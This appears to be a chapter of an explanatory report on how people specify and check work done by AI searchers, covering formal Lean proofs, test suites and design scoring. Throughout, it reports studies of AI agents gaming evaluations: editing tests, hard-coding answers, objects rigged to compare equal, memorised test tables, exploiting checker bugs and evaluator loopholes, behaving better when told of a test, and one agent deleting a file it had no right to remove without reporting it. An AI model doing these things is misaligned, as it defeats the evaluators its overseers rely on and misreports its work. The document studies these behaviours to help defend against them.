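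The formal statement also had a separate fault, an unintended extra hypothesis. Such a hypothesis can make a theorem easier to prove by giving the searcher more to assume. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof did not use it, so the error did no harm. Anyone can test whether a proof needs a hypothesis by deleting it and running the proof again. Erdős's 1997 wording affected the result much more, and checking the Lean code against that wording would not have revealed the harder version.

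The answer to the first part of problem 741 depends on which kind of density is meant. The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it, in the limit as N grows, but this limit may not exist. For numbers whose first digit is 1, the share keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9, so the set has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9, but no exact density. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that an AI agent disproved the problem's statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density remains open.

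The same agent had attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, which came from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of those seven as unambiguously resolved. When they assembled problems of their own, Bloom settled such ambiguities beforehand. If a problem contained several possible questions, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

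### The acceptance procedure of FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom built for the research group Epoch AI, consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The searcher must prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean. Fifty of the statements came from *Formal Conjectures*. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that each was faithful to the original problem.

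A program called Comparator decides whether to accept a submission. Its makers designed it to withstand searchers that try to cheat, which is sensible because the Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. Each clause of the procedure rules out a particular kind of failure.

| Clause | Failure it excludes |
|---|---|
| The submitted theorem must be identical to a trusted statement that the principal holds | The searcher proves an easier theorem that resembles the conjecture |
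| Every definition behind the statement must be identical to the trusted one | The searcher redefines a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial |
| The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms | The searcher assumes the result, or leaves a gap under a placeholder |
| The kernel replays the whole proof from the beginning | The searcher switches off the kernel's checks or exploits a bug in the tools that write proofs |
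| Only the text of the proof leaves the searcher's machine, and it compiles in a sandbox | The searcher alters its copy of Lean, or hides code that tampers with the verdict |

Without the second clause, a searcher asked to prove there are infinitely many twin primes could redefine "prime" as "odd". The fourth clause addresses a problem that has already occurred. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three claimed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that had benefited from a bug in older versions of Lean. The bug let a command report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem.

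The principal still has to trust the kernel, Lean's *Comparator*, the sandbox and above all the statement. Comparator's documentation warns about tasks in which the searcher must fill in part of the statement. Suppose the principal asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, expecting the answer "true" or "false". The searcher can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove it equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so someone has to inspect every answer that fills in part of the statement.

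Adamczewski and Bloom avoid the difficulty by asking only for a proof or a disproof. One of their problems is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark contains three conjectures, one for each number.

Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a $300 limit. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the others resolved none. No mathematician had to check the proofs for errors, whereas Feng and colleagues needed human graders for every candidate.

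### Numerical verifiers

Many principals check answers with a program written for the particular problem instead of requiring a formal proof. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents 113 mostly unsolved problems with such verifiers. Some require an object, such as a denser packing, and the verifier checks every property the object must have. This check is as decisive as a proof, and the cap set search worked the same way.

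Other problems ask for an exact formula for a number known only approximately. The verifier evaluates the candidate formula and compares the result with a reference value to as many as 20 digits. Agreement is strong evidence that the formula is correct, but not proof. For instance, e raised to the power π√163 agrees with the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 to 29 significant digits but is not equal to it. Wang and colleagues therefore treat accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. To guard against answers that reproduce the digits without explaining them, they give at most five significant figures in the prompt and use a language model to reject formulas with hard-coded constants or numerical root-finding.

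A verifier can also reject correct answers. Adamczewski and Bloom cite FrontierMath: Open Problems, an Epoch AI collection in which each problem has its own verifier. In July 2026 Epoch withdrew two of the problems because their verifiers could not detect correct solutions reliably enough. Another limit is that a verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties, but the searcher cannot succeed if no such object exists. Epoch estimates that this makes 10–40% of the problems in the collection unsolvable. If the problem is given as a formal statement instead, the searcher can prove its negation.

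Requiring a formal proof also excludes some correct answers, because a searcher may find a valid argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if it relies on standard results that Mathlib lacks. Formal proof is possible only where someone can state the problem in Lean. A numerical verifier is therefore a good choice when the principal wants an object whose properties a short program can check completely. General theorems need a formal statement, even though some sound ideas will probably go unrewarded.

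### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function ζ, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib's statement of it fits on one line, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. In words, it reads:

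For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

A number theorist can check this in a few minutes. The second condition removes the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It is correct because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the convention that caused the error in the Fermat example. The third condition is there because ζ has no finite value at 1, but Lean has to assign it one.

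The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, certifies the proof on four grounds.

1. The statement is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal sixteen months before the proof appeared.
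2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. The community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to it.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several checkers by other programmers accepted the exported proof. They worked on an inert file, so that no code hidden in the original could interfere.

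The community used several checkers because any one of them might have a bug. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs earlier in the year. Some people worried that a searcher might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had never seen an AI agent attempt this unprompted. He wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is sound. It checked the whole export in just over three minutes.

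A principal who wants to understand why a theorem is true, as well as know that it is, has to ask for an explanation in the specification. Nobody needs to read the 17 million lines of Lean code to know that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true, but checking the code doesn't explain why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks of the code and found no errors. He has also drafted a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, but its second version is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

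This division of labour depends on people being able to read the statement and the definitions behind it. In the autumn of 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The Xena post points out that the formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. In such cases most of the human work moves from the proof to the statement.

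### How to audit a formal statement

An auditor starts with the definitions, tracing each term in the statement down to vetted library definitions and checking at every step which values it allows and what happens at zero. *OEIS Open* (2026) notes that conjectures about integer sequences carry relatively little risk because they involve only whole numbers and elementary operations. Any new definition needs small theorems to test it. *Formal Conjectures* asks its contributors to prove such theorems, and supporting statements like these make up more than a third of the collection.

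The auditor next tries trivial cases, such as zero, the empty set and the smallest permitted values, and then looks for an easy proof or refutation of the whole statement. Automated provers are useful here. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs them on both its statements and their negations, and most of the successes reveal errors in the statements. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of roughly 2,000 open research problems, includes a benchmark of 200 formal statements. Two AI reviewers examined each statement, one comparing every clause with the source and the other looking for loopholes that would let the problem be settled easily. They sent 22 of the 200 back for repair.

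Contradictory hypotheses need a separate check. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other. This check needs a finished proof, so the principal should run it on whatever the searcher returns, even after carefully auditing the problem statement.

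The third step is to derive known consequences. If the statement is right, easy special cases should hold and well-known facts should follow from the definitions. Mathlib, for example, contains proofs that its zeta function equals −1/2 at 0 and vanishes at the negative even integers. A wrong definition would be unlikely to satisfy all of these. The auditor can also look for consequences that are too strong. For *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the researchers took some results from the literature as given and had GPT-6 Astra spend several hours trying to prove more from them than they thought possible, or to find a counterexample to one of them. It did not prove the stronger theorem, but it found false claims in two of the published sources.

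Finally, the principal obtains a second version of the statement, most easily by translating it back into English. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), one model is told to translate the Lean statement literally, keeping any errors, and another compares the translation with the original conjecture. This catches a missing hypothesis or a changed conclusion but can overlook subtler faults. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals that passed such a comparison even though its hypotheses were contradictory.

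A stronger test is to have someone formalise the problem again by another route and then prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. For the Riemann hypothesis, Gomes and Kontorovich wrote a statement using the Dirichlet eta function,

η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s)) ζ(s).

The first factor is zero only at points where the real part of s is 1. So η and ζ have the same zeros where the real part is between 0 and 1, which is where all the non-trivial zeros of ζ lie. A mistake in either version would probably block the proof of equivalence. The test won't catch a mistake if both authors misread the problem in the same way, so at least one of them should work from the original source rather than the first formal version.

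### Novelty and interest

A valid proof of the intended statement may still be old or unimportant. Of Aletheia's 13 successes, five were solutions it had found in existing papers, and three were its own solutions but were already in the literature. The other five seemed new, though three of them solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues had at one stage counted nine as apparently new. Checking the literature and the intended meaning took them longer than any other step. One solution duplicated an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, and another problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. Their experts judged that none of the five apparently new results would make a research paper by itself.

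Someone who wants a new theorem needs an acceptance criterion for novelty, separate from the one for correctness, and experts in the field to apply it. Palomar, a registry of formal proofs described in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), mechanically checks that a proof establishes its formal statement and uses a model to compare that statement with its description in words. It leaves judgments of novelty and significance to experts.

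If the principal chooses the question, it is easier to decide before the search whether an answer would be interesting. Bloom picked only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. If the searcher chooses its own questions, someone has to judge afterwards whether its results are interesting.

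## Specifying a program by tests and by formal conditions

Program synthesis is the search for a program P such that a condition φ(x, P(x)) holds for every input x. The condition has the same role as the formal statement of a theorem in Lean and carries the same risk, since a program may satisfy it without doing what the principal wanted. Most principals write tests instead. Tests check a program on a limited number of inputs, so a searcher has far more ways to pass them than to satisfy a condition on every input.

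### Synthesis from a condition and a grammar

In syntax-guided synthesis, which Alur, Bodik and colleagues set out in 2013, the principal fixes the condition φ and also a grammar, which lists the expressions a program may contain. Suppose the principal wants the larger of two integers a and b. The condition is

P(a, b) ≥ a, P(a, b) ≥ b, and P(a, b) equals a or b.

The grammar might allow a, b, 0, 1, sums of these, and expressions of the form "if E ≤ F then G else H". Without the "if" form, the task would be impossible, because no sum of a, b and constants gives the larger number for every pair. A very permissive grammar makes the search harder, because there are many more programs to try.

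Counterexample-guided synthesis is a common way to run the search. A generator proposes the simplest program that satisfies φ on all the inputs collected so far. A verifier then looks for any input at all on which the proposal breaks φ. If it finds one, that input joins the collection and the generator tries again. For the larger of two integers, a run might go like this:

| Round | Inputs (a, b) collected so far | Proposal | Counterexample from the verifier |
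|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a | (0, 1), where the proposal returns 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | b | (1, 0), where it returns 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0), where it returns 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) | a + b | (1, 1), where it returns 2 |
| 5 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) | if a ≤ b then b else a | none exists |

Several conditionals fit the four inputs in the last round, and this run happens to produce the right one first. If it had produced "if a ≤ 0 then b else a" instead, the verifier could have returned (1, 2) as a counterexample, and the run would have needed another round.

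The verifier passes the negation of φ to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas. For arithmetic this simple, the solver can establish that no such values exist, which proves the program correct for all infinitely many pairs without checking them one by one. Programs with loops and complicated data are harder to verify, and the solver may run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

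In round 4, the program a + b gave the right answer on all three inputs collected so far. A principal whose test suite contained only those inputs would have accepted it.

### Sorting a list

Suppose the principal wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this condition. If the principal adds that the output must be as long as the input, a list of zeros of the right length satisfies both conditions. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input still isn't enough. For the input [3, 1, 1], the output [1, 3, 3] is in order, has the right length and contains the same two values.

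The missing condition is that the output must be a permutation of the input, so that each value occurs equally often in both. With the condition on order, this leaves exactly one correct output for each list of numbers. The searcher can still choose any sorting method, but the program must return that output.

The same two conditions may not fully determine the output when the program sorts records. If it sorts employees by salary, two people on the same salary may come out in either order. A principal who wants them to keep their original order has to add that as a third condition.

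A sorting routine in C usually rearranges the list in place, so its specification should also limit what other memory it may change. ACSL, a language for writing formal contracts for C functions, does this with the *assigns* clause, which names the memory the function may change, here only the list itself. The *requires* clause gives the conditions that must hold before the function runs, for example that the list occupies valid memory. The *ensures* clause gives the conditions that must hold afterwards, here that the list is in order and is a permutation of the original. The tool Frama-C turns the code and its contract into logical goals and passes them to automated provers.

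An AI system can write the contract as well as the code. *AutoICE* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models in an evolutionary search that starts from a plain-language description and produces C code with an ACSL contract. At best, Frama-C verified 90.36% of the results, compared with 85.36% for the leading earlier approach. When the description covered only what the function should do, with no hints about the contract, the rates were 88.33% for *AutoICE* and 65% for the earlier approach.

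Verification here means that the code fulfils its own contract. AutoICE's search score gives a candidate one point for passing Frama-C's basic checks and another if the provers succeed. It doesn't measure whether the contract matches the description. A function that fills the list with zeros could get full marks under a contract that requires only that the list be in order. Anyone who lets the searcher draft the contract therefore has to audit it like any other formal statement.

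### What a finite test suite leaves open

A test usually consists of one input and the expected output. There are 2²⁵⁶ functions that return yes or no for each of the 256 possible values of a byte, and 2¹⁵⁶ of them pass any given set of 100 tests with different inputs. One of these looks up the 100 expected answers in a table and returns "no" for every other input.

Tests work better in practice than this count suggests, because a programmer trying to solve the general problem rarely writes something that is right on 100 varied inputs and wrong on most others. That reasoning is weaker when a searcher selects programs by their test results. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 299 random tests with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so someone checking a single program could put some trust in a pass. But if a searcher tries 1,000 such programs against the same tests, about 50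 will pass.

Principals who can write φ as code but cannot prove that the program satisfies it can instead run the program on fresh random inputs and check φ on each output. For sorting, a few lines of code can check that the output is in order and is a permutation of the input, so nobody has to work out the expected outputs beforehand. The searcher can't memorise inputs that don't exist yet, but the checks may still miss rare errors.

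### Patches that passed their tests

Researchers in automated program repair faced this problem well before language models wrote code. GenProg, a repair system from around 2010, copies, deletes and swaps statements in a faulty program until the program passes its test suite. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined those repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015) and found correct patches for only two of the 55 bugs. For 37 of them, the reported patches did not even produce the right outputs on the test suite. The scripts that ran the tests were at fault, as some checked only whether the program had exited normally. Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many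 correct patches as GenProg had.

In the same year Smith, Barr and colleagues tested repair tools on students' programs that came with two independent test suites, using one to guide the repair and the other to judge it (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*). When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break behaviour that the second suite checked as to fix it. Better coverage in the first suite led to better patches. The students also overfitted to their tests, and the tools did no worse than the students.

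Language models write much better patches than GenProg, but a passing test is still weak evidence that a patch is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B repaired software and tested its own work. In about half the runs, the first test that passed came from the same file or module as the hidden tests used to judge the patch. In those runs, 28% of the patches still failed the hidden tests.

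### Visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of larger programs. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see a written specification and tests that covered each feature separately. A held-out suite tested the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test would do all three in one query. The specification already required these combinations, and a reference program passed both suites.

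The gap is

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed).

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out results varied widely. The largest gap between visible and held-out pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so a long program doesn't necessarily have a large one. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines of code built around a table of memorised test inputs.

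Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking, arguing that a genuine solution would pass both suites. That definition is too broad. A memorised table is clearly an exploit, but a gap can also appear when an agent builds each feature in good faith and fails to make them work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with many of the failures being of this second kind. The difference hardly matters to a principal deciding whether to accept a program, but it does matter for choosing a remedy, because telling an agent not to cheat won't help it design a better database.

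### Can an instruction replace a better test?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without this ambiguity. It alters the tests of existing programming problems so that they contradict the written task. In one problem, the right answer for a certain input was 2, but the altered test required 3. The agents had instructions to follow the written task, so any program that passed the altered tests violated their instructions.

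OpenAI's GPT-5 did this on 76% of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of a similar set of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that returned a special answer for the tested input, or that counted how often the tests had called a function and changed the function's output based on the count. Another method was to return an object programmed to count as equal to whatever the test compared it with.

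A principal who discovers such behaviour may try to forbid it in the prompt. Asking the model not to cheat made no difference in METR's 2025 test, but Zhong and colleagues found that stricter prompts greatly reduced cheating on short problems with contradictory tests. When told little more than to implement the function and leave the tests alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time. Under the strictest prompt, they were told to stop and explain the fault if a test was inconsistent with the task, and not to shape the code to pass it. GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the larger software tasks, however, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time under a similarly strict prompt, compared with 66% under a looser one.

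Later studies also found that instructions help more in some cases than in others. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its user would not want. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. Telling models not to use the specific exploit brought the rate of exploitation close to zero in the sales setting but made less difference in the two programming settings. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. A prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the anti-cheating prompts, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test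 infrastructure.

That shift points to a basic limit of instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that their prompts named the exact exploit they were measuring, but a principal with a new task seldom knows all the exploits. Training may also counteract the prompt. In four pairs of openly available models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the version without that training.

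An instruction takes little effort to write and is worth including, especially if it tells the searcher what to do when the tests are wrong. It cannot replace a better test, because its effect depends on the model and the task, and the principal would need a better test to check whether it had worked.

### How an accepted shortcut spreads

The wording around a task can also undo a prohibition. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on agents that could read each other's work. Each agent received a problem from ImpossibleBench with one wrong test. Vaid always forbade the agents to tamper with the tests or write special answers for them, and asked any agent that could not complete the task to write ABORT and explain why. Most experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna.

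Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when there was no earlier work to read. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence accurately described the evaluator and gave no permission to cheat, but an agent could infer from it that nothing enforced the rule against cheating.

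When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Vaid then left the code unchanged but added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, which reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission. The code also gives them a working method, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

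Warnings worked much better before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it already had that label. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, cheating spread from a single cheater planted by Vaid. Three rounds after the first effects appeared, 30% of agents were cheating without warnings, compared with 12% when honest agents posted them.

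The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for the others). When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so starting each task with a new agent removes most of the carry-over. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one wrong test.

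FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also keep a shared record of accepted work, because each prompt contains earlier programs that scored well. A program that scored well by cheating would therefore enter later prompts automatically, though Vaid did not test such loops. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In an evolutionary search, that would mean running some hidden tests before a program enters the database and reserving others for the final decision.

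### Models that cheat less

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The rates below for the Claude and Grok models come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report.

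| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models have plainly improved, but a cheating rate measured on one benchmark does not carry over to other tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a different set of tests that tempt models to cheat, with average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark on agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. A model that behaves better when told of a test may also behave better in a benchmark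 than in ordinary use. Fable 5.2 still exploited a weak grader in a programming task, and in some runs it misreported the numbers its own code used.

If the searcher is well behaved, a passing result is more likely to come from an honest attempt, and the searcher is more likely to report a faulty test than to work around it. But good behaviour doesn't fill gaps in the specification. An honest searcher may still return employees with equal salaries in the wrong order, or build features that fail when used together.

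Even a low rate of cheating can add up over a long search. If each run had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the probability of at least one cheat in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. A search that keeps the highest score will select the cheat whenever it outscores the honest work, so the principal still needs an evaluator that can distinguish cheats from honest work.

### What to fix for a program

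The first thing to specify is the interface, because other code depends on it. The interface covers what callers may send, what they get back and what happens when the input is invalid. For a sorting program, it also covers whether the program may change the original list. The searcher should not be allowed to add requirements for callers. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents working under a file of rules, and one of them began requiring a particular header in requests. The hidden tests never sent that header, so the agent's pass rate fell by about a third, even though its own new tests passed and it reported success. The same file lowered each of the other agents' pass rates by less than 2.5 points.

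Next, the principal should write down the properties that every output must have, as code where possible. A formal proof is worth the effort when the function is small and an error would be serious. In other cases, checks on random inputs give much of the benefit. The principal should also specify whether the properties or the tests take priority if they conflict, since the searcher may be the first to notice the conflict.

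Held-out tests should exercise features in combination, as SpecBench does. The principal should use them sparingly, because each result the searcher receives makes them a little more like visible tests. They establish whether a program works, not whether the searcher cheated. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that held-out tests added very little to the detection of cheating, whereas a language model that read the code was highly effective in clear cases. A principal who wants to know why a program passed should have a person or a model read the code.

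The searcher must not be able to change the tests, the scoring script or the settings that control them. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding all the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those problems and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write special answers for them. It therefore makes sense to let the searcher read some tests, keep others hidden, and restore the original files before scoring.

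Finally, the searcher needs a permitted way to report that the task is impossible. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw a similar effect in a data-entry task where one file was empty and some models invented a summary of the missing article. Once the prompt allowed models to skip a task they could not solve, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. The option is not enough by itself. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had it, and most still cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. The principal also has to accept a justified report of impossibility as a legitimate result and make sure the evaluator does not reward a false pass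 instead.

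## Scoring a design: objectives, hard constraints and simulators

A search for a lighter part, a denser packing or a molecule that binds more tightly has no single right answer to test for. Instead, the evaluator gives each design a numerical score, and the searcher tries to improve that score by any means the evaluator permits. The principal therefore has to decide which requirements count toward the score, which are hard constraints, and how far to trust the calculation or test rig that produces the score.

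### Hard constraints and penalties

Suppose the principal wants the lightest possible part. A part of mass m is under a stress of 1000/m, and a hard constraint caps the stress at 100. This rules out every mass below 10, so the answer is m = 10.

The principal could instead allow any mass and charge a penalty of w for each unit of excess stress. The searcher then minimises

m + w · max(0, 1000/m − 100).

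For masses below 10, the derivative of the score is 1 − 1000w/m², which is zero at m = √(1000w). With w = 0.05, the searcher returns m = 7.07, where the stress is 141. This is the right answer under the score it was given, because the part saves 2.93 units of mass and incurs a penalty of 2.07. Its total is 9.14, compared with 10 for the lightest permitted part.

At m = 10, each unit of mass removed adds about ten units of stress, which adds 10w to the penalty. If w is at least 0.1, the penalty outweighs the mass saved, and the searcher returns the permitted m = 10. Penalising the square of the excess works less well, because that penalty is almost flat near the limit and a slight violation always improves the score. Even with w = 1, the stress settles at about 100.05.

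The principal can calculate the safe weight here only because they know the formula. In an open-ended search, a new kind of design may save more mass per unit of stress than any design the principal considered when choosing the weight. A limit that must not be exceeded should therefore be a hard constraint on the final result.

Penalties are still useful during the search because they guide it toward valid designs. Under a pass-or-fail rule, masses of 9.9 and 1 fail alike. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and used both penalties and pass-or-fail rules. For packing copies of a shape into a larger copy, they added the overlapping area to the size of the container as a penalty, chosen so that no locally optimal arrangement could contain an overlap. AlphaEvolve fitted eleven unit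 cubes into a cube of side 2.895, where the previous record was 2.912. For packing squares into a square, they scored every invalid arrangement as minus infinity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results for several numbers of squares, but not for some of the larger numbers. The two problems differ too much to show that the penalty caused the better result.

A penalty can also be large enough to act as a hard constraint. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a large set of whole numbers up to N in which no pair broke a certain rule. The score was the size of the set divided by N, minus the number of offending pairs. The fraction cannot exceed 1, so any set with an offending pair scores zero or less.

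### Loopholes between sample points

Some conditions must hold at infinitely many points, but a program can sample only a few. For example, cos(20πx) equals 1 at every multiple of 0.1 and −1 halfway between them. An evaluator that checks only multiples of 0.1 would accept the function as positive everywhere, although it is negative on half of the number line. A finer grid would catch this function but miss one that oscillates faster.

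Limiting the slope of f can guarantee that it stays positive between samples. If f changes by at most L per unit of x and the samples are h apart, f can never fall more than Lh/2 below the lowest sample. If samples taken every 0.1 all equal 1, any L below 20 guarantees that f stays positive. This limit excludes cos(20πx), whose slope reaches about 63.

Georgiev and colleagues made a similar repair in a problem about finding the smallest possible density of triangles in a network for each density of links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, and each gave one point on a graph of triangle density against link density. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than that under the optimal curve, which mathematicians already knew. The optimal curve bulges upwards in places, and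 AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the straight lines cut off the bulges.

The repair used the known fact that as the density of links increases, the minimum density of triangles never falls and rises by at most three times the increase. The evaluator now drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to its right, and measured the area below all of them. That area contains everything under the true curve, so no choice of points could beat the optimum. The search then converged on the correct curve.

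In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve, it could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate to earn an impossibly high score. The group would now allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, a restriction that had worked well on related problems. This restricts the form of the answer and leaves the evaluator unchanged, which is a good choice when the principal doesn't need the excluded candidates.

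Exact checks may be too slow to run on every candidate. For one problem, the group had a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For another, they sampled coarsely during the search and more finely afterwards. A principal can also use a fast evaluator during the search and a strict one to decide which candidates to accept. The fast one still has to be fairly accurate, or the search will waste time refining candidates that the strict one will reject.

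### Trivial solutions and smooth scores

A searcher may also settle on an answer that is valid but useless. Georgiev and colleagues looked for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an inequality about how often small patterns occur in networks. A completely uniform network makes the two sides equal, which is as close as a network can get to being a counterexample without being one. The group therefore penalised nearly uniform networks. They found no counterexample, but such a penalty would also steer the search away from any counterexample that was nearly uniform.

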